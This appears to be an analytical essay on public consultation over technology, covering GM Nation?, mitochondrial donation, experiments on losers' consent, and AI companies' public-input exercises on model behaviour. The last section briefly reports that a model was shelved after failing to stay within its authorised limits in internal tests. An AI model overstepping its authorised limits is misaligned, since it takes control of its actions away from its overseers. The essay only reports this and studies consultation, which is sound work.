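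The increases were confined to issues that people hadn't argued about much before. On the three most prominent issues (the monarchy, the Australian head of state and New Haven's airport), the average didn't rise. It went up by about 8 points among participants who finished the poll well informed and down by about 11 among the rest. List and colleagues had expected less improvement here because they thought familiar issues had already acquired a shared structure. That explains only part of the result, because the average on these issues was only 75% before discussion, and when people rank three options without ties, at least two-thirds of them will always fit some line.

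Assisted dying is as prominent as any of those issues, so a panel that discussed whether it is wrong might gain little meta-agreement. How an assistant should talk about it is a newer question, and in that respect more like electricity supply in Texas. The company might therefore get more meta-agreement by asking its panel only about the assistant. But people who think the subject is a matter of life and death may not separate the two questions.

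Meta-agreement also has a weakness that matters when the sponsor writes the briefing. The same 99 people could settle on a different line, and the choice of line decides which setting wins:

| What people think the settings differ in | Order along that line | Who changes their lower choices | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the assistant goes into the subject | Refuse, inform, advise | Advisers, to advise, inform, refuse | Inform |
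| How much care the person gets | Inform, refuse, advise | Informers, to inform, refuse, advise | Refuse |
| How strongly the company protects people from a bad decision | Inform, advise, refuse | Refusers, to refuse, advise, inform | Advise |

Refusal falls in the middle on care because the person gets a helpline, which offers more than a page of facts and less than a conversation. All three lines are reasonable ways to think about the choice. Each one ends the cycle without changing anyone's first choice, but each produces a different winner.

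A company that wanted its assistant to give advice could write a truthful briefing about protecting people from bad decisions and get a majority for advice. In the polls that List and colleagues studied, the line that fitted the most people changed on eight of the thirteen issues. The winning option also changed on eight, though not exactly the same eight. First choices were changing too, so the new lines may not have caused the new winners. A company could still guard against steering the panel by letting members decide for themselves how the settings differ before briefing them. It could also collect full rankings at the start and the end and publish both, so that outsiders could check whether the winner had changed while people's first choices stayed the same.

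## Whether consultation on earlier technologies was followed and accepted

Whoever runs a consultation decides what the briefing says, which answers to treat as the public's, and what to do about them. British governments had to make these decisions twice in about ten years, first on genetically modified crops and then on a fertility treatment that uses eggs from two women.

### GM Nation?

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's genes directly, for example so that the crop survives weedkiller. GM tomato paste and cheese caused little controversy when they reached British shops in the mid-1990s, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, but public concern then grew. Before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, the government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones,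 Walls and colleagues, 2006) explains that the government pledged to take lay people's views into account alongside its expert advisers' views. Ministers kept the decision itself, and the debate's official objective, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to give them "meaningful information" about the public's views "to inform decision making".

The public had unusual influence over the questions. A steering board independent of ministers ran the debate, which began with workshops where ordinary people said what they wanted to discuss. In the summer of 2003, anyone could attend an open meeting or fill in a questionnaire. There were more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned the questionnaire. Just over half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* (2003), a campaign site's copy of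 newspaper coverage, includes a comment that the public had emphatically rejected GM technology in the debate.

But the people who took part had chosen to. GMWatch's *UK GM debate tense start* (2003) lists journalists, scientists and campaigners in the audience at the Birmingham meeting. The board had expected this, so it also recruited 77 people who had not been active in the dispute. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning more about GM, and met again. At first they were less hostile than people who had filled in the questionnaire, and less sure of their views. By the second meeting they saw some benefits, such as new medicines, but were more worried about the risks. The board concluded that people's attitudes to GM harden as they learn about it. Without a control group, it couldn't rule out other explanations, including two weeks of hostile news coverage.

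FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that a team of independent researchers with behind-the-scenes access to the debate spent a year collecting data. They found the debate innovative and important but thought it had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. In a representative survey, a large group was neither for nor against GM, but opponents still outnumbered supporters, so the debate seems to have been right about the direction of public opinion.

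In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban on GM crops. She agreed in principle to one type of GM maize, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in field trials. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it because the conditions made it uneconomic, and no commercial GM harvest followed.

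The British government approved a maize that most participants in the debate didn't want, and a company's commercial decision kept it out of Britain's fields. The absence of the crops therefore doesn't show that the government did what the public asked. The trials alone could explain why ministers opposed the other two crops. The debate may have had some influence by making ministers stricter about the conditions for the maize, but that is hard to establish.

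Ministers also had little freedom to refuse GM crops outright. European Union law, which then applied in Britain, let a government ban an approved crop only on evidence that it was harmful. Many participants at the 600 meetings objected to GM crops because they distrusted the companies that sold them or thought it wrong to interfere with nature, but neither objection gave ministers legal grounds for a ban.

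### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. About 1 in 6,500 children has a mitochondrial disease, and many of these diseases are fatal, according to BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report*. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The child has DNA from three people, and a girl can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children. Some opponents think it wrong to alter what future generations inherit, and some object to a version of the technique that destroys embryos. Better evidence about safety would not answer either objection.

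British law let researchers use mitochondrial replacement but did not let clinics offer it. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to lift the restriction by regulation, "in anticipation of significant advances", as a health minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Mitochondria replacement* (2013). The government then asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, described the task as taking "the public temperature", according to the Progress Educational Trust, a genetics and fertility charity.

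The HFEA's *Mitochondria replacement consultation* (2013) had five strands:

- workshops in three cities, at which 30 people from varied backgrounds met twice and learned about the disease and the treatment, as Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015) describes
- a representative survey of about 1,000 people
- an open questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 responses
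- open meetings
- a patient focus group

Most people in the workshops and the survey favoured mitochondrial replacement, while most of those who answered the open questionnaire opposed it. The HFEA used the open responses to learn what arguments people had, and relied on the recruited participants to judge how widespread support was. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations* quotes the HFEA's conclusion that there was general support for the treatment "so long as it is safe enough to offer in a treatment setting" and regulated.

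A survey was a sensible way to estimate support for the treatment, since an organised campaign can get its members to answer an open questionnaire in large numbers. But a survey counts a mild yes, given after a short explanation, the same as a lifelong conviction that the treatment is wrong. On Hampshire's view, the HFEA owed opponents an answer to their arguments however many of them there were.

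The GM debate had the same split between volunteers and recruits, and critics of GM relied on the volunteers. A sponsor that sees the answers before deciding how to weigh the two groups can favor whichever one agrees with it. A company consulting the public about its assistant's answers on assisted dying could avoid suspicion of doing this if it published how much weight each group's answers would have before it opened the questionnaire.

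Objectors did not think they had been given a fair hearing. BioEdge complained that the HFEA's advice ignored critics who saw mitochondrial replacement as a step into genetic manipulation, and more than 30 bioethicists wrote to *The Times* to express grave reservations. Progress Educational Trust's *Have Your Say on Mitochondria Replacement*, written by a participant, said the organisers cared more about the process of discussion than about what anyone said, because they needed to appear impartial.

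In 2013 the government cited the consultation and a panel of scientific experts as its basis for going ahead with mitochondrial donation, according to the UK Government's *Mitochondrial donation consultation*. That document opened a second consultation in 2014. BioWorld's *UK moves one step closer to legalizing mitochondria donation* (2014) reports that the second consultation was about the details of the regulations. The government was no longer asking whether to allow the treatment, but most respondents opposed it anyway.

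Parliament still had to approve the regulations. In February 2015 MPs passed them by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote, and the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against a delay. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

Refusal was more realistic here than in the GM case. The government could have left the restriction in place by doing nothing, and Parliament could have rejected the regulations, though not amended them. But ministers had held the power to allow the treatment since 2008, and nobody knows what they would have done if the workshops had opposed it. Objectors finally lost to an elected Parliament, which would have had the authority to decide even without a public consultation.

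### Counting what a sponsor adopts

A better way to measure uptake is to track each recommendation separately. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports that the French government rejected 53% of the proposals from the citizens' convention on climate, which preceded the one on assisted dying, and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. That leaves about 10% adopted intact.

Even this kind of count can mislead, because it gives minor and major proposals the same weight. Some of the 10% may already have been government plans, and some changes may have improved the proposals. The figure is still some evidence that sponsors often choose among recommendations.

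### Why the losers' view matters most

Researchers who study whether people accept decisions look mainly at losers' consent, which is acceptance of a decision by people who preferred a different one. A couple who hoped for mitochondrial donation would probably have called the 2015 vote fair however Parliament had reached it, so their approval is weak evidence about the procedure. If an opponent of the treatment accepts the vote, she must have a reason other than the result, possibly that the procedure was fair.

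Nobody seems to have measured this properly for either British case. Researchers have instead run survey experiments, in which people read about an imaginary decision and rate it. Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week, then told each one that the decision had gone against their wishes. They randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum had decided, and whether a citizens' assembly had given advice first. Ireland suited the experiment because its assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage were well known.

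People rated the decision's fairness, and their own willingness to accept it, from 0 to 10:

| What people read | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parliament decided, with no assembly | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Change if an assembly's advice was overruled | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Change if an assembly's advice was followed | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Change if a referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

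An assembly whose advice was followed raised people's ratings of fairness by 0.37 standard deviations and of acceptance by 0.22 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings were spread. When the advice was overruled, the small increase in acceptance could easily have been due to chance. It made no clear difference whether politicians or voters overruled it.

Parliament decided against the view of everyone in the study, so the assembly had always disagreed with them when parliament followed it and agreed with them when parliament overruled it. This means people were more content when both the assembly and parliament were against them than when the assembly agreed with them and was overruled. They may have thought that their view had been fairly tested in the first case, and that politicians had dismissed it in the second. The assembly's opinion doesn't seem to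 have persuaded them, because they were equally likely to change their minds about basic income whatever they had read.

All of the benefit came from people who distrusted politicians. Those who trusted them gave much the same ratings with or without an assembly.

In this experiment, ignoring an assembly left a government no worse off than never holding one. But in a similar Belgian experiment on transport policy, van Dijk and Lefevere found that ignoring the advice could leave perceived legitimacy lower than consulting nobody, as Germann reports in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*. Neither experiment tested what happens when a sponsor ignores one panel after another, as a company that consults before every new model might do.

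### Later experiments

Germann ran a second Irish experiment, published in 2025, with 1,308 people, all again on the losing side. When they read that the assembly closely mirrored the population, perceived fairness and acceptance each rose by about 60% of a standard deviation, more than in the first study. But if university graduates were over-represented by just five percentage points, the gain roughly halved. Biases of 20 points could remove it.

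Real panels often have biases of that size, because most people turn down the invitation. Only 3% of those invited to a large Belgian assembly agreed to attend, and 7% in British Columbia. Organisers can correct for a few characteristics, such as age and sex, but not for everything that makes someone willing to give up several weekends.

Other recent studies found weaker effects. Saude (2025) surveyed people in five European countries and found that reading about a climate assembly made little difference to most of them. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham 2026), a conference paper, compared assemblies with other kinds of advice, using 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Decisions seemed more legitimate with advice from an assembly than with no advice, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Only opinion polls made decisions seem less legitimate. Advice of any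 kind improved ratings most among people who didn't get the decision they wanted, but it didn't make them more willing to accept it.

That last finding conflicts with both Irish experiments. Those experiments may have measured the effect at its strongest, because they used a single issue on which the Irish public was fairly evenly split and described the assembly in some detail. Graham's ranking of written consultations is also awkward for organisers. The HFEA had good statistical grounds for giving its open questionnaire little weight in judging public support, but the wider public may find a questionnaire that anyone can answer fairer than a panel they have almost no chance of joining.

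People also don't necessarily want panels to have the final say. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, showed 2,039 German adults pairs of imaginary citizens' forums and asked which they preferred. People were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a forum if its decision was binding. They preferred forums that were large and randomly selected, and that reached a clear majority. They were also about 6.5 points more likely to choose a forum whose conclusion they agreed with. Pilet et al. (2023) found that support for citizens' assemblies in 15 Western European countries also depended partly on whether people expected to like the result.

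### How much winning matters

If people favour procedures that give them what they want, fair procedure may increase acceptance less than these experiments suggest. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments that tested this in Sweden. In some, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave real school classes about $290 and had them either donate it to charity or spend it on a party. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance roughly twice as much as a better procedure did, and often far more.

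They then repeated the test on 1,001 randomly selected Swedes, using a proposed local ban on begging, which was a live controversy at the time. Either the local council or a referendum made the decision. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the effects worked like this:

- A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123. Each full point of perceived fairness was worth 0.467 of acceptance, so this route added 0.123 × 0.467, or about 0.057. A small negative effect by other routes reduced the total to 0.024, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.
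- Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.258, which added 0.258 × 0.467, or about 0.121. It also raised acceptance directly by 0.295, for a total of 0.416.

People accept decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, but their judgment of its fairness depends more on the result than on the process itself. In this experiment, winning improved people's opinion of the procedure about twice as much as replacing the council with a referendum did.

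One of the school experiments comes close to consultation. An expert decided what to do with the money, and some classes, but not others, could discuss the options first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, whereas getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.177. With only 118 pupils, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect on acceptance.

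People on the losing side may be even harder to satisfy on moral questions. Esaiasson and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Linda Skitka suggesting that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little about how it was reached, though other researchers dispute this. Germann and colleagues found that assemblies worked about equally well on people with strong and weak opinions, but they studied basic income. People can feel strongly about that without believing that the other side wants to license killing, as some opponents of assisted dying believe.

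People who take part in the discussion may be easier to satisfy. Blais, Daoust and colleagues surveyed 101 people who spent a weekend in 2023 discussing four changes to local elections in Longueuil, near Montreal (*Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*). Those who had lost votes were about as satisfied with how the assembly had gone as those who had won every time. However, the participants had volunteered, the issues were fairly dry, and everyone knew the results were not binding. People who were satisfied with the assembly could also still resent a law that came out of it.

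### From acceptance to the right to decide

These experiments are good evidence about perceived legitimacy because the researchers assigned the procedures at random. An assembly can improve losers' opinion of a decision, mainly when the sponsor follows its advice, but it is less certain to make them accept the result. The effects are averages across people who read a short description, often of a procedure they had never encountered. In the first Irish experiment, 22% of participants couldn't remember afterwards whether an assembly had been involved.

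None of this can establish normative legitimacy, because people rated the decision as fairer on the strength of a consultation that never happened. The researchers had made up the paragraph describing an Irish assembly on basic income. A company could get the same improvement in ratings by describing a consultation that it had run badly or not at all. Esaiasson and colleagues quote a warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

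The same gap can arise without dishonesty. Ireland's 2016–18 citizens' assembly over-represented educated and better-off people, but according to Germann the Irish media hardly discussed this. The second Irish experiment suggests that many people would have thought less of the assembly if they had known, even though its composition would have been the same.

Losers can also mark down a fair process because it went against them, in which case their low rating is no evidence that the decision-maker lacked the right to decide. Someone who says in a survey that she is willing to accept a decision hasn't consented to it in the sense that Simmons requires, because saying no would have changed nothing.

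The findings bear on philosophical views that include predictions about how people behave. They would not change Arneson's view, because losers' resentment matters to him only if it makes a procedure's results worse. They are more relevant to Hampshire's, because he expected a hearing to help losers respect the result. The Swedish pupils who had a hearing thought the process was fairer, but they were hardly any more willing to accept the expert's decision.

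## Who was asked about AI systems, and what they were allowed to decide

Britain's fertility regulator knew which public to ask about mitochondrial donation, because Parliament was going to decide the matter for Britain. An AI company has no obvious public to consult. If its assistant answers questions about assisted dying in a hundred countries, the company has to choose whom to ask, and that choice could change the result.

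### Users, everyone affected, or everyone subject to the decision

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan pointed out in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that a vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote.

If the company asked only its users, who are easy to contact, it would leave out the disabled man who never uses the assistant and fears what it tells his relatives. It would also leave out people who avoid the assistant because they object to it.

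If everyone the setting affects should be asked, it is hard to say who that includes. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the idea is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He thought the only consistent version includes everyone any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody in the world.

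Being affected by a choice doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision may change all their lives, but that doesn't mean the five of them should vote on whom she marries. A dying patient might similarly object to strangers having a say in what her AI assistant tells her.

Other theorists think people are owed a say in the decisions they have to obey. This works well for states. People who live in France have to obey French law on assisted dying, so they have a claim to help make it. But an AI assistant doesn't order anyone to do anything, so on a strict reading nobody has to obey its settings. A looser reading would include people who can't realistically avoid the assistant, but the company would then have to work out who they are.

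Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. A terminally ill user would then have more say than a healthy one. The archbishop would probably object, because he thinks everyone has a large stake in whether their society accepts helping people to die.

Unlike a vote, a consultation doesn't have to produce a single result, so it can avoid part of this problem. The company could ask users, non-users, patients and disabled people separately and publish each group's answers. It would still have to pick one setting, but outsiders could see whose answers it had followed.

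### What a sample can and can't show

If a company picks *n* people at random and a share *p* of them give a certain answer, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 out of 100 such samples fall within that margin of the true share. For 1,000 people who split evenly, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random sample of 1,000 is about as precise for the whole world as it is for Belgium.

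A random sample is much less precise for small groups. A sample of 1,000 will contain about ten members of a 1% minority. With ten people the margin of error is roughly 31 points, so the company would learn almost nothing about what the minority thinks. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 384 members of the minority, and a random sample would need more than 38,000 people to include that many. It would be cheaper to recruit the 384 directly and give their answers less weight when estimating what the whole public thinks.

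These figures assume that everyone has the same chance of selection and that everyone who is selected replies. Survey firms more often recruit volunteers and match them to the population by traits such as age and income. The formula doesn't measure the resulting bias, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

The company also has to decide how to combine answers from different countries. Suppose its assistant has 80 million users in one country, where 60% want it to give advice about assisted dying, and 10 million in each of two others, where 30% do. If every person counts equally, 54% want advice. If every country counts equally, the average is 40%. The company could therefore use the same answers to report a majority for or against advice.

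Counting people treats individuals as equals, while counting countries stops one large country from setting the rules for several small ones. The European Union uses both tests for most of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Here advice would pass the population test, because the country where most people want it has 80% of the users, but fail the country test, because that is only one country out of three. But a demanding rule like this favours the assistant's existing setting, which the company chose.

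### Anthropic's public constitution

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, separates several questions about public consultations, including who takes part, at which stage, which design decisions they are asked about, and how their answers influence the result. The best-documented early case is from 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation that participants saw: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

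For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey firm's tools didn't cover it. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

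Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of doing so.

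Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. For example:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
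| 86% | 85% | 0.73 | Included |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | Excluded |
| 95% | 50% | 0.48 | Excluded |

Group size makes no difference. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, about 90% of all participants would agree with the statement in the last row, but the smaller group's doubts would still keep it out. This protects minorities that are large and distinctive enough for Polis to detect. A 1% minority would probably disappear into one of the two groups.

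The number of groups affects which statements pass. A statement that 90% of every group supports would pass with two groups, scoring 0.81, but fail with four, scoring 0.66. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and set the cut-off to take the same number from the public.

The statements also received fewer votes each than the sample size suggests. Participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of at most about 140 per statement. The margin of error for a typical statement is therefore about 8 percentage points, and it is larger when voters are divided into groups.

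For a subject such as assisted dying, the method's main limitation is that it leaves out whatever people disagree about. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of the other want the assistant to explain how to apply for assisted dying where it is legal. That rule scores 0.27 and fails. A rule requiring refusal might do even worse. The public constitution would then contain no rule on the subject, and the company or the model would have to decide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Rawls also looked for principles that both sides accept, and his approach has the same weakness, because agreed principles may not settle the choice.

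The public's answers changed a model's behaviour. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and one based on those answers. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did as well as the other at language and mathematics. It refused more often to give political opinions, but was more likely to explain why the moon landing was real. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

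Anthropic had not promised to use the results in its products. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The addition helps a group that majorities can easily overlook, but Anthropic chose which principle to take and has since published a new constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, concludes that attempts to make alignment democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although major developers have clearly explored them.

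### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, but they didn't comment on the text of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec.

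Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Unless OpenAI adjusted for this, Americans had about eight times the influence they would have in a survey that represented the world's population. A larger American share might be justified in a survey of OpenAI's customers, but that survey would represent only users, not everyone the models affect.

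To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document, which could have raised the agreement. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the subjects where consultation matters most.

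People can also appear to agree because nobody has offered them the answer they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If the answers are all similar, ranking them can't reveal the full range of people's views. OpenAI partly addressed this by generating three of its four answers to reflect different opinions, but it still decided which opinions to include.

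OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher up the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-wide rules. Those are also the rules that users are least able to change themselves. OpenAI has nevertheless described this kind of feedback as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped.

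*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the work by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new text clarified that this meant content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerned. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale voter targeting. That may well have been the right decision, since participants had judged individual answers, not the effects of millions of people receiving them. But the refusal shows that OpenAI treated the public's view as one consideration among several.

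A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. In August 2025, OpenAI postponed allowing it until it had done more research on safeguards. Less than two months later, it announced that it would allow erotica. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman told critics that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to technical problems in testing and a new focus on business customers.

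OpenAI therefore took three different positions in seven months, and the survey can't explain all three. Someone who looked only at October would have thought OpenAI was doing what the public had asked. Altman also defended permission as if it involved no moral choice, though people who object to AI erotica would say that OpenAI had decided against them. He was right that nobody elected the company, but that is as much a reason to doubt its authority to permit things as to forbid them.

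OpenAI can also rewrite its whole Model Spec later. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a later version built around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Mowshowitz points out that few people would disagree with any of the five, but they often conflict. If a company consults people about individual answers and later changes how it ranks its values, it can undo their influence without changing the wording they helped to write.

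### Stanford's deliberative polls

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several exercises that gave people more time and information than either survey. They include the two Meta forums whose effects on opinion Goyal and colleagues studied. The last column shows the margin of error for a simple random sample of the same size, so the real uncertainty is probably larger:

| Exercise | Sponsor or organiser | Participants | Subject | Margin |
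|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Metaverse forum, 2022 | Meta | 6,342 in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | 1.2 points |
| Generative AI forum, 2023 | Meta | 1,529 in four countries | How generative AI should behave | 2.5 points |
| Deliberation on AI policies, October 2025 | Stanford's lab | 202 across the United States | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | 6.9 points |
| The same deliberation, Colorado group | Stanford's lab | 52 in Colorado | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | 13.6 points |
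| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft | 503 in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents | 4.4 points |

Participants in these exercises could advise, but they had no power to decide.

The Industry-Wide Forum was about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve each action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

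Outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, but the check wasn't completely independent because one of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also a partner in the forum. The Project's announcement of the partnership, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, acknowledges that while people debate how much freedom to give agents, companies are already deploying them and "decisions are de facto being made".

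Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Neither Meta's account nor Stanford's names a product that changed because of the forum. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, one of the sponsors, said the results underlined the importance of what her company already focused on. She may be right, but results that match a company's existing priorities give it no reason to change anything, so her agreement isn't evidence that Cohere acted on them.

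The Colorado exercise was about a law, not a company's product. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in housing, health care and employment. Participants were discussing proposals that Colorado's elected representatives had already passed into law in 2024. It isn't clear whether the exercise affected what lawmakers did next.

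The lab's two groups illustrate the boundary problem. Coloradans have to live under the law, while other Americans may feel its effects if companies change their products nationwide or other states copy it. Keeping the groups separate let readers compare them. But with only 52 Coloradans, an even split in the group would be consistent with anything from about 36% to 64% support in the state. A random group of that size would also have about a 59% chance of containing nobody from a 1% minority.

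### How a system should behave, and whether to release it

In their exercises, the companies asked participants how AI should behave or how people should use it. None of the companies let participants choose whether it should release a particular system. By contrast, participants in GM Nation? could object to growing GM crops at all.

A company can use people's answers about how a system should behave to support a release they oppose. Suppose 55 out of 100 people think the company shouldn't offer an assistant that discusses death. When the company asks all 100 which setting the assistant should use, 80 choose neutral information, including many of the 55, who see it as the least bad option. The company can then truthfully announce that 80% of the people it asked support its setting. It would have to ask separately whether people want the assistant at all, and include "don't release it" among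 the answers.

Companies have an obvious reason not to ask people whether they want a product. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public would align AI with society's expectations, ease people's anxiety and "boost adoption". Those aims are compatible when people are worried about something the company can fix, but not when they have considered the product and don't want it. A consultation designed to increase adoption is unlikely to reveal that they don't.

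There are better reasons to limit what the public decides about a release. Whether a model can help someone break into a power station's computers is a factual matter, and testers may have to keep the details secret. A panel also can't meet every time a company updates a model. But people could decide in advance how much risk they would accept for which benefits, and testers could then judge whether a model stays within that limit. The same division of work could apply to the assistant's safety filter.

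### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest demand for a public role in deciding whether to build a system came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

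A company that consults the public can usually go ahead if people are silent, divided or uninterested, but under the Statement developers would have to wait. Public support alone wouldn't be enough, because the scientific condition would also have to be met. An instrumentalist such as Arneson might accept the scientific condition but see no need for public support, while a consent theorist might think that even with strong buy-in, the people who refused would still have a complaint.

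The Statement does not define strong buy-in. A poll could be the cheapest way to measure it, but 53% support in a sample of 1,000 is within the margin of error of an even split, and many respondents might know little about the subject. A deliberative poll would measure more informed opinion, though the participants in Dallas had moved most of the way back to their old policy views within ten months. Votes in national legislatures would carry more authority but leave out people whose governments aren't accountable to them.

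A worldwide measure would also need a rule for combining countries. In the three-country example, 54% of people supported advice, but most people in two of the three countries opposed it. If opinion on superintelligence looked like that, supporters could claim a majority of people and opponents a majority of countries. The boundary problem would be easier than usual, because a technology that powerful could affect almost everyone, so nobody could plausibly argue that only its users should have a say. But somebody would still have to choose the measure, which could decide the result, and announce that the world had passed it.

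### The release decisions of 2026

OpenAI made two prominent release decisions in September 2026, both reportedly because of danger. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and planned to restrict the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

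The company exercises of 2022 to 2025 didn't ask about either decision because they all took place before OpenAI had to make them. OpenAI may have sought other views, but it couldn't have learned from a survey whether GPT-6.1 Astra would stay within its limits. Public opinion could have helped it decide who should bear which risks, a question technical tests don't settle. Releasing Astra in stages gave some organisations its benefits before others, and keeping its strongest abilities from most people protected potential victims of attacks but denied some defenders a useful tool.

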